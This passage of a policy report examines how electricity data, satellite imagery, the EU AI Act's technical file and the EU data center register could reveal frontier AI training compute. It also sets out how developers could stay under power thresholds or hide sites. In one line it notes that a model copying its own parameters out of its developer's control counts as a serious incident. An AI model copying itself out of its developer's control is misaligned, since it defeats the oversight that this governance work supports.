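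The match isn't always so close. Product specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it could find, but it had used those figures to adjust its model, so the comparison isn't an independent test. Epoch estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so when it reports 100 megawatts of IT power, the true figure is usually between about 70 and 140.

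Some mistakes are much larger. Epoch's model first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips despite having no visible fans. For the OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

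As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. The database misses many sites under 100 megawatts and many outside the US. Other analysts may struggle to repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the satellite images, and that the consultancy SemiAnalysis sells its own model only to companies.

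### How long a site would take to reach a threshold

A site's power can be used to estimate how fast it could train a model. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is still the usual reference for comparing AI chips. It is rated at 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling bring the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The chip can reach about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, but in a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so this estimate uses an assumed 40% of that maximum.

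A 100-megawatt site can then run about 71,000 chips. Together they perform 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 350,000 seconds, or four days, and 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days. The table repeats the calculation for three power levels that appear in laws or bills, and for the capacity that the NAACP gives for the 27 turbines in Southaven.

| Power | Where the figure comes from | H100 chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
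|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | EU register of data centers | 360 | 2.2 years | 22 years |
| 20 MW | US moratorium bill, New York's bill | 14,300 | 20 days | 200 days |
| 50 MW | New York's executive order | 35,700 | 8 days | 81 days |
| 100 MW | Worked example | 71,400 | 4 days | 40 days |
| 495 MW | Southaven turbines | 354,000 | 20 hours | 8 days |

These times assume that the entire site is used to train one model without interruption. They also depend on the power estimate, which is uncertain. If the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of 100 megawatts, and the chips achieve between 30% and 50% of their maximum speed, the time to reach 10^26 operations could be from 23 to 76 days. That is precise enough to distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 0.5-megawatt one, but not to show whether a particular run ended just above or just below a legal threshold.

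The last row is the most speculative. xAI may not use all of the turbines at once, some of their power may go to a third data center it is planning next door, and Colossus 2 may also draw on the public grid. It would be safer to say that Southaven's turbines could support a 10^26 run in days or weeks than to give the figure of eight days.

### How a fixed megawatt figure drifts

The H100 figures are already out of date. Epoch believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 perform about twice as many operations per second. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. Epoch assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by mid-2025 uses the B200, which Nvidia rates at 1,200 watts and about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. With Epoch's overheads included, each B200 needs about 2.5 kilowatts.

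Epoch AI projects that computing capacity at Google's Omaha site will more than quadruple by the third quarter of 2028, while the site's power grows by two-thirds. In September 2026, Epoch's *Google Omaha* put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, running on 237 megawatts of IT power. Epoch projects that this will rise to 904,000 on 395 megawatts.

The next table gives the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP at the same power levels, still assuming 40% of maximum speed, which may be optimistic for 8-bit training. The last column uses the mix of chips that Epoch projects for Omaha.

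| Power | H100, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit | B200, 8-bit | Omaha's projected 2028 mix, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 22 years | 11 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 20 MW | 200 days | 102 days | 73 days | 38 days |
| 50 MW | 81 days | 41 days | 29 days | 15 days |
| 100 MW | 40 days | 20 days | 15 days | 8 days |

Under the original assumptions, a developer would need 45 megawatts to reach 10^26 in 90 days, so a 20-megawatt threshold would easily catch the site. With B200s the requirement falls to 16 megawatts, and with the chips projected for Omaha it falls to less than 9. With either chip, the developer could stay under the threshold without splitting up the work or hiding anything.

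A 20-megawatt rule should keep covering the very largest projects for years, because the largest training sites are growing much faster than chips are improving. Computing capacity at the largest AI data center has been doubling about every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, and xAI's new permit allows 60 times as much power as the threshold. But an official who wanted to know about every run above 10^26 operations would have to keep lowering the threshold or, better, ask for the number and type of chips.

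### What an overseer would still need to know

Energy data help people enforcing catastrophic risk policy find out who is training a frontier model, when, and with how much compute. Enforcers would also want to know what the model can do and what safeguards it has, but they would need other sources for that.

| What an overseer needs | What energy data supply | What outsiders learned in Memphis |
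|---|---|---|
| Who is training | Usually the site's owner, often not its user | xAI, behind two companies with other names |
| How much compute | An upper limit, if the chips are known or guessed | Generating capacity, but no count of chips |
| When | When new power arrives, but not when a run begins | Arrival dates for the first 18 Southaven turbines |
| What the model can do | Nothing | Nothing |
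| What safeguards it has | Nothing | Nothing |

xAI is an easy case for the first row because it builds data centers for its own models. Many other developers rent. Epoch often knows who owns a building but not who uses it, since the contracts are often secret. Even at Omaha, which Google owns, it marks Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user.

A site's yearly electricity total doesn't separate training from inference. A 100-megawatt site running at full power uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. That could be nine successive training runs of 10^26 FLOP under the H100 assumptions, or a year of answering chatbot requests with no training. Epoch AI counts sites that experiment on, train or deploy models, so its figures don't separate these uses either.

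Hourly electricity readings might help distinguish training from serving users. A big training run would tend to hold demand steady for weeks, whereas demand from users rises in the day and falls at night. But a company could fill quiet hours with other work, and few environmental reporting rules would require hourly data.

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Five 20-megawatt sites have the same power as one 100-megawatt site, although sending data between them takes extra time. Epoch counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center when they share an owner or operator, but it doesn't always know whether they are networked. In Memphis, the generators for Colossus 2 are in one state and the computers in another, so even a conscientious official in either state would have had records of only one or the other.

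Even perfect data on training compute would not fully show what a model can do, because its abilities depend on more than its training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways developers can add capability afterward. They can let a model reason for longer or try a problem many times, connect it to tools and a lasting memory, or compress its abilities into a smaller model that runs on an ordinary computer. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute for each answer.

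Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how weak a power threshold could become. On the original H100 assumptions, a 100-megawatt site would perform 10^24 FLOP in under ten hours, and the 0.5-megawatt site in the table would take 81 days.

Electricity data have one advantage over legal thresholds for training compute, because a power meter also records the electricity used for inference. Ansari found that the thresholds in the EU and the US, and comparable benchmarks in Britain, impose no duties based on inference. A sharp rise in a developer's power demand, by contrast, could alert an overseer even if no new training run had taken place. The overseer would then have to ask the company what the extra power was for.

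### Cloud providers as a source of the missing facts

The owner of a rented data center knows much of what a power estimate leaves out. Ansari summarizes research on using cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who buy large amounts of compute for advanced AI, much as banks must verify their customers to prevent money laundering. Heim and other colleagues proposed a broader role in which providers would also secure compute, keep records, verify what customers report, and enforce rules against them.

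Such records would complement Epoch's estimates. Power data would show that a large site exists and roughly how much it can compute, while the provider's records would show who rented it and for how long. Comparing the two would also help expose errors in either. If a provider reported customers using 20,000 chips in a building with enough fans and generators for 70,000, an inspector could ask about the difference. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have created some of these records by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers.

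Customer checks wouldn't have revealed much about xAI, however, because a company that trains its models in its own data center has no independent provider to report on it to the government. An overseer would have to rely on reports from the company itself, which outside estimates of its power use could help to check.

Inference is harder for intermediaries to monitor than training. A customer training a frontier model rents many chips for weeks, while a deployed model handles huge numbers of small requests, often sent by other programs. Inspecting those requests would also intrude on users' privacy. Ansari rated 20 methods for overseeing AI in use and found that 15 already have working commercial technology, but none was adequate against a capable state running the models itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

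### Checking agreements between countries

Electricity data could matter most where an overseer has no power to demand information. If two governments agreed to limit large training runs, each would want to check the other's compliance without relying on its word. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to do this and places energy monitoring and satellite observation among those that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country.

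Power data are better for ruling out a violation than for proving one. Suppose inspectors know that a site has never drawn more than 5 megawatts and has no chips faster than B200s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take the site about 290 days at normal efficiency, and 116 days even if every chip ran nonstop at its full rated speed. If the site opened two months ago, the inspectors can rule out such a run. But they can't conclude from power data that a 500-megawatt site has broken the agreement, because the site might be using that power to serve customers.

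Outsiders can already study some sites abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a report from November 2026 on a Huawei data center in China. But publishing rules vary widely between countries, and without permits, analysts know much less about a company's plans before construction starts. A government could also try to hide a site by placing it beside a steel mill or another heavy user of electricity.

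Generating power on site would hide a data center from anyone watching only the public grid, but Memphis suggests that the generation itself can be detected. Gas turbines are loud, hot and visible from above, and in the US they are subject to air regulation. The evidence in Memphis came from pollution controls that might never apply to a developer using clean power. A data center with a grid connection and backup batteries would need neither gas turbines nor diesel generators, so many of the air permits that analysts now use would disappear if environmental campaigners got the cleaner sites they want. Analysts could still examine cooling equipment and substations, but they would lose one of their better checks unless a law required owners to report their power use directly.

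## The EU AI Act: one file for training compute and energy use

Outsiders had to work out xAI's computing power in Memphis from its turbines, but the EU's AI Act requires developers to record compute themselves. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into their products) must keep a technical file on it. The file lists the compute used for training and, on the next line, the energy used. If the compute is high enough, the company must also assess the model for large-scale risks and reduce them.

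### Adjacent lines in Annex XI

*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires a developer to keep the file up to date and provide it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Annex XI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces in full, lists the file's minimum contents. Item 2(d) covers the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations, and the training time. Item 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute used. Item 2(c) covers the training data and any methods for detecting bias in it, so the same file also includes information relevant to the fairness agenda.

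Article 53 also gives the Commission a single power to set detailed methods for measuring and calculating both figures. The Commission would do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under an existing law.

None of these provisions requires developers to use less energy. The Act leaves that to voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article, the suggested subjects for these codes include assessing and minimizing the environmental impact of AI systems, for example through energy-efficient programming and training.

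The Act requires the file even for quite small models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce certain kinds of output, such as text. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the Commission first proposed 10^22 and raised the figure after a consultation. Training with 10^23 FLOP on H100 chips uses just under 100 megawatt-hours, about what 11 homes use in a year. A threshold based on concern about the grid would be higher, so this one makes sense only as a rough test of what a model can do.

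One large exemption covers developers who release a model under a free and open license and publish its parameters. They don't have to keep the file unless the model is among the most advanced, but they lose the exemption if they charge for access.

### What the Parliament wanted in 2023

The European Parliament had asked for much more. Its June 2023 negotiating position would have required developers of "foundation models", roughly the same category, to follow standards for cutting energy use, resource use and waste once such standards existed. Developers would also have had to build their models so that others could measure and log the energy they consumed, and to register each model in a public EU database with a description of the computing power and time its training required.

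The final Act still requires documentation of energy use, but the duty to reduce it was dropped in the negotiations, as was the public register of foundation models. Losing the register set back both agendas, because environmental campaigners and independent safety researchers can't look up a model's energy use or compute.

The Parliament's position contained no compute threshold. Negotiators added the stricter tier for the most advanced models in the last months before the political agreement of December 2023. The talks were private, so outsiders can't rule out that negotiators gave up the energy duties in exchange. But the main dispute that autumn was whether to have binding rules for these models at all. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, which would have weakened both agendas. The energy duty was also easy to give up because it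 depended on standards that didn't exist.

Those standards have been slow to arrive. SDIA, a sustainability group, notes that the Commission sent its request to European standards bodies in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, says in *Energy and resource efficiency* that those bodies haven't yet delivered the energy standards, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined. A binding duty to meet the standards might have had little effect so far.

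### Compute and energy on the form

Until there are standards, the most detailed instructions are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show compliance with the Act. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already paired a section on computational resources with one on energy consumption. In the final Transparency Chapter, the European Commission (2025) links the documentation commitment to the first part of Annex XI, and developers record the details on the *Model Documentation Form*. The table puts the form's relevant fields in plain words.

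| Field | What the AI Office can see | What national authorities can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | FLOP, to the nearest power of ten |
| How the developer measured compute | A description | The same |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, or "N/A" | The same |
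| How the developer measured energy | A description, including any missing information | The same |
| Compute for a sample task after training | FLOP, to two significant figures | The same |
| The sample task and hardware | For example, producing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on 64 chips | The same |

The chip-days are especially useful for oversight because an official can use them to learn the type and approximate number of chips, which no permit in Memphis disclosed. The form's example is a run of 90 calendar days that took 400,000 chip-days on one type of chip and 200,000 on another. Dividing the total by 90 gives an average of about 6,700 chips running at once. This estimate is rough because the form requires only one significant figure. When the first digit is 1, the true number could be almost 50% higher than the reported one.

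National authorities receive energy use to two significant figures but compute only to the nearest power of ten. An official who could guess the chip type might estimate compute more precisely from the energy figure than from the compute figure. The drafters evidently considered compute more sensitive.

The form has no field for carbon emissions, water use, or training location. So an official can't tell from the form alone which data center a model was trained in, even if that data center appears in the EU's separate register.

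Developers may also sign only some chapters of the Code. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the documentation duty. The Act still requires xAI to record compute and energy use, but not on this form or to this precision.

### From chips and hours to FLOP and megawatt-hours

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow two ways of estimating training compute. One starts from the hardware:

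C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H the maximum speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that maximum they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. At a maximum of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed 50% utilization, its training compute comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

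The other method estimates C from the size of the model and its training data. For some large language models, C is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Because this method uses no information about chips, it works for a developer whose cloud provider won't share any, but it can't provide an estimate of electricity use.

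A developer who has recorded chip-hours for the hardware method needs only each chip's power draw to estimate energy use, the next entry in the file. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the figure used in the Memphis estimates, the same 370,000 chip-hours come to about 520 megawatt-hours.

Estimating energy use from FLOP alone requires more guesswork. At 40% of maximum speed, H100s would need about 9,700 megawatt-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. Newer B200 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic would need about 3,500 megawatt-hours. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so the file would list the same compute for both runs. A falling energy figure could therefore mean a smaller training run or the same run on more efficient chips.

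Officials can use the compute and energy figures to check each other only if the developer didn't calculate one from the other. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but its meters show that training took 20,000 megawatt-hours. With H100s running at normal efficiency, that much electricity would produce about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as an inefficient run, but the AI Office would have a reason to ask. If the developer had instead calculated the energy from the compute, as Annex XI allows, the figures would agree even if the compute figure were wrong. Officials can use the form's question about methods to tell whether the energy figure was measured or calculated.

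Even a rough comparison of reported compute and energy can catch large errors. The form's sample entries, which only show how to write the numbers, are 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 100 megawatt-hours. A training run using that much compute on H100s would need about 23,000 megawatt-hours, so anyone who submitted both sample figures for the same model would be wrong about at least one.

Smaller errors are harder to catch. The guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may really have used 1.17 × 10^25. Energy figures rest on too many assumptions to show whether the true total was above or below 10^25.

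### Safety duties above 10^25

That line matters because the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Such a model counts as having systemic risk, which the Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer has to notify the Commission but can argue that the model lacks those capabilities.

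If the classification stands, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission counts it as a serious incident if a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control. The developer must also add a second part to the technical file, covering its evaluation results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and how the system's components fit together. Under the Code, this second part belongs with the safety paperwork, so in practice the Act's single file becomes two sets of documents.

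A model's energy use can also help bring it under the safety duties. The Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII requires it to consider training compute, among other criteria, and lets it judge compute from indicators such as cost, training time and estimated energy consumption. An energy figure that lawmakers required for environmental reasons could therefore count as evidence in a safety decision.

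### Who can see the file

Very few people can see the file. The AI Office has to request it, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model receive some of the other information in the file, but nothing about compute or energy. Anyone with access must protect trade secrets.

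The public document summarizes the content used for training and mainly helps copyright holders. Residents near a data center and climate researchers have no right to see the energy figure. Developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but they don't have to disclose the energy figure until a regulator asks for it.

Companies understandably want this secrecy, because a competitor that knew a model's training energy and chip type could estimate its compute. The energy figure is useful to an overseer for the same reason.

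### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2, 2025. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't penalize anyone for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

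Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the duties the Commission said it would enforce. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models, and developers of the most advanced models must also address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The required documentation includes energy use, but Xinhua's list doesn't mention it.

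The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that the office expected companies to have drafted their documentation during the grace period. He adds that it sent developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an employee who knew that a compute figure was false could report it.

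Staff may be the tightest limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Putting energy next to compute in the law took policymakers almost no effort, but checking the figures takes more. A specialist who spends a week on a developer's electricity calculation can't spend that week testing a model for dangerous capabilities. This competition for staff time would be mild if the energy work also helped to verify compute, but sharper if the office had to rate models for efficiency.

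### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, did not change the main provisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its best-known effects are to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, ban systems that make nonconsensual intimate images and simplify paperwork for smaller companies. The Commission's website marks the passages that the Omnibus amended and shows none in Articles 51 and 53. Article 53 still refers to the compute and energy items by number.

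The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, removes the Commission's power to give the Code of Practice general validity across the EU through a formal act of approval. The stated reason is that the codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. The Commission therefore can't use that route to make the Code's form a general requirement. If it wants all developers to report energy in the same way, it will have to use its power over measurement methods or wait for the standards.

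The Omnibus also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, subject to the usual budget procedure. It gives the office detailed powers to enter business premises and examine records when it supervises certain AI systems, including those whose developer also made the underlying model. These powers concern the finished system, such as a chatbot. The office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an energy ministry couldn't use these powers to find out how much electricity a company uses.

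### The electricity that models use after training

Environmental critics think these requirements ask too little of AI companies, and SDIA calls the list "meager". The critics' most serious objection is about inference, the stage when a trained model answers requests. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal and technical analysis, distinguishes inference from training and fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose). A popular model answers requests every day, and within months this can use more electricity than training the model did.

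Annex XI of the Act refers to the energy consumption "of the model", without limiting it to training, which is broader than the Act's critics sometimes acknowledge. The Code's form narrowed this to training energy. For inference, providers report only how much compute a sample task takes, not how often people use the model, so an official couldn't calculate total inference compute from the form.

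Compute is an unreliable basis for estimating the electricity used in inference. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* found that simple estimates based on FLOP significantly understate actual energy use. The results depend heavily on the length of requests and answers, the software and the chips. Annex XI's fallback of estimating energy from compute therefore works much better for training than for inference.

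Part of the reply to the critics is that there is no agreed way to measure the energy used by inference. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that has developed a star rating for their energy efficiency, describes inference as a much more complex problem than training. It adds that training figures are also hard to verify, because outsiders often have to trust the developer's data.

The Commission is working on methods for measuring AI's energy use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission asked for views on measuring energy across a model's whole life, including inference. The Commission said a full picture requires data on computational resources, electricity consumption and hardware. An overseer of frontier models would want much the same data. The underlying study also covers a possible energy and emissions label. A public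 label could address the complaint about secrecy, but one that showed only a grade would help someone choosing a chatbot more than it would help a researcher studying AI's electricity use.

The Commission could add the missing figure for total inference energy to the file without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI by delegated act to reflect technological developments. Climate researchers could use the figure if someone published it, and safety officials could use it to spot a jump in inference, as they could with a power meter.

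### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Safety advocates often object that training compute is a weak guide to what a model can do. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most appropriate approach for now. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the Commission, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex models and to verify what developers report.

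In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that the smaller one inherits some of its abilities. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller one's total. A capable distilled model could therefore stay below 10^25 even though the whole process used far more.

The guidelines also exclude safety evaluations and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, which is sensible because thorough testing could otherwise push a company over the threshold. It also makes sense that they leave out failed experiments, which improve the model only through what people learn from them. All this excluded computing still uses electricity, so a developer that calculates its energy use from the official compute figure will report less than the project consumed.

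Defenders of the threshold can argue that it determines only which developers officials look at first. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, and it can exempt a developer whose model turns out to be weak. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, including when algorithms and hardware improve.

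The Commission would first have to learn that a distilled model was dangerous, though. Neither the compute nor the energy figure would indicate this, because both are low for a small training run. The Commission would need test results, which the Act requires developers to document in detail only after the model has been classified as having systemic risk.

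## The EU register of data centers

The AI Act's technical file records how much energy a developer used to train a model, but not where the training happened. Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), a separate law usually called the Energy Efficiency Directive, created a European database of yearly figures on data centers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) specifies what it contains. The aims are to save energy and water, use more renewable power and reuse waste heat.

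### What operators report

The reporting duty covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Sites that serve only defense and civil protection are exempt. The operator, the company that runs the building, reports by May 15 each year on the previous calendar year, though the first deadline was September 15, 2024. It reports through a national scheme if its country has one, and otherwise directly to the database.

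| Subject | What the operator reports | Value for finding frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type of data center, opening month | Identifies the building but not its customers |
| Power and energy | Installed computing power; yearly energy use of the whole site, its computing equipment and its backup generators | Sets an upper limit on computation |
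| Water and cooling | Total and drinking water, refrigerants, temperatures | Little |
| Waste heat | Amount reused and its temperature | Little |
| Renewable energy | Amounts from certificates, purchase contracts and on-site generation | None |
| Grid support | Services to the grid, battery capacity | None |
| Capacity | A performance score for servers, petabytes of storage | Some, indirectly |
| Data traffic | Bandwidth, and data sent and received | Some |

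Operators have to measure their energy use and keep records of their meters for at least ten years. That makes the figures better evidence than those reported under the AI Act, which developers may estimate. But in the first year an operator could leave out even its total energy use if it gave a technical reason.

### A server score that leaves out AI chips

The capacity figure almost certainly misses AI chips, although it looks like the most useful figure for overseeing AI. It is the sum of the servers' scores on SERT, a set of test programs that exercise a server's central processors, memory and storage. The regulation lets operators take a score from a table of processor part numbers, and it does not mention graphics chips or other accelerators. By that method, two servers with the same central processor would get the same score even if one also held eight H100 AI chips that did nearly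 all its computing.

An official could still use this omission to infer where AI chips might be. If a site uses 100 megawatts but has a low server score, AI chips are the most likely explanation, though cryptocurrency mining might look the same. The comparison is rough because operators only have to score servers installed since June 2024, so a low score could also mean that the building is full of older machines.

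### Who can see the figures

The Commission can see every entry, while national governments can see only those for sites in their own territory. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the EU. Averages for one type or size of data center appear only if the group has at least three sites. The top size category starts at 10 megawatts, so it includes both modest commercial sites and the largest AI campuses.

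All information about individual sites in the register is confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, traced this rule to industry lobbying. In its first draft of the regulation, the European Commission (2023) wrote that governments, consumers and industry needed reliable information from data centers, and it planned to publish the data in aggregated form. In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article. It classed all information on individual sites as commercially confidential, which would also block freedom of information requests. The final text, published that March, included the article almost word for word.

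AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares Microsoft's wording with the Commission's and finds that the regulation's preamble also borrows from Microsoft. A Commission spokeswoman rejected the accusation of copying, according to The News' *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The Commission also told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is partly right, since the directive already limited the public database to aggregated figures, but the industry added a blanket rule against releasing a single site's figures to anyone who asks.

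The rule keeping these figures confidential may be unlawful. Article 12 requires governments to make operators publish their figures, except where trade secret laws protect them, but the regulation in effect treats every figure as protected. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that this could breach EU transparency rules, including those under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam thought officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reported that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause.

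### Sites that never reported

By April 2026, only 36% of eligible data centers, around 770, had reported, according to EU figures that Schmidt and Joyner cite. That implies about 2,100 sites were eligible and more than 1,300 had not reported. The Commission considered 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable.

Slow national lawmaking may be one reason. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* states that operators must report now, although Ireland is still writing Article 12 into national law. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2024) also complained of "significant legal uncertainty" in the early rules and wanted the first reports limited to the directive's own, shorter list.

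Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if it published each site's figures. But most operators hadn't reported even with a guarantee of secrecy, so an official looking for AI sites can't treat a building's absence from the register as evidence that it is small or doesn't exist.

### Public labels and the plan to triple capacity

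In 2026 the European Commission began turning the register into a public rating system. Its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would have the database generate a yearly label for each site that reports. Under the Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the label would give the site's name, operator, region, opening date and size category, with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The draft would lift confidentiality only for the information on the label.

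Labels like these would help outside analysts such as Epoch AI, who could use a list of names and regions to look for the buildings in satellite images. The labels would not show how much electricity a site uses. The energy grade compares a site's total consumption with that of its computing equipment, so a huge AI campus with efficient cooling could get an A.

The same draft would stop collecting figures on data traffic, because the label wouldn't use them and some operators found them hard to report. The loss to AI oversight would be modest. Traffic could help distinguish a training site from one that streams video, but it would help less with a site that answers text requests, which also moves little data for the energy it uses. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment.

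A revised draft from July requires operators to meter their computing equipment rack by rack, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Those readings could help locate the dense racks typical of AI, but the register would receive only the total. The Commission published the final version, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on September 21. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council would have two months to scrutinize it, and that the first labels should appear in 2027.

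The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards. It is consulting the public until December 14 and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Meanwhile, the EU wants to triple its data center capacity. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to strengthen Europe's cloud computing and AI, and Linklaters expects officials to use the new ratings in sustainability assessments under the act. The research group SOMO has questioned the proposal's effects on market concentration and transparency, and its *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* (2026) includes the Commission's response. In November, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) described a leaked draft that would leave new environmental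 commitments voluntary.

### Could an official identify a frontier training run?

Suppose a company rents out space in a building to customers who own the computing equipment inside, which can draw up to 100 megawatts. The company reports that the equipment used 700,000 megawatt-hours last year, about 80% of its maximum, and that the whole site used 840,000 megawatt-hours.

A yearly total doesn't separate training from inference, so this one could cover eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, 24 on B200s, or none. The official wouldn't know which chips were in the building or who was renting them. The regulation also lets operators of shared buildings collect the figures from their customers anonymously.

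The information would also arrive late. If a developer began a training run in January 2026 and finished it in March, the electricity it used might not appear in the register until May 2027, as part of the total for 2026. By then the developer could have released the model and started on its successor.

Like other power data, the register is better for ruling sites out. A run of 10^26 FLOP on B200s takes about 35,000 megawatt-hours, or an average of 4 megawatts over a year. An official could rule out any site that used much less, unless it had newer chips or was doing only part of a larger run. The 500-kilowatt threshold is far enough below 4 megawatts to include any single site that could train a frontier model within a year.

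The AI Office could also compare the register with a developer's technical file. If the file gave 97,000 megawatt-hours for a training run that began and ended in the same year, the office could list every EU site that used at least that much energy that year. But the developer might have trained the model in the US, where the register doesn't apply. An official could therefore use the register to find European sites large enough for frontier training, but not to tell whether a given site was doing any.

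### The smallest legal changes

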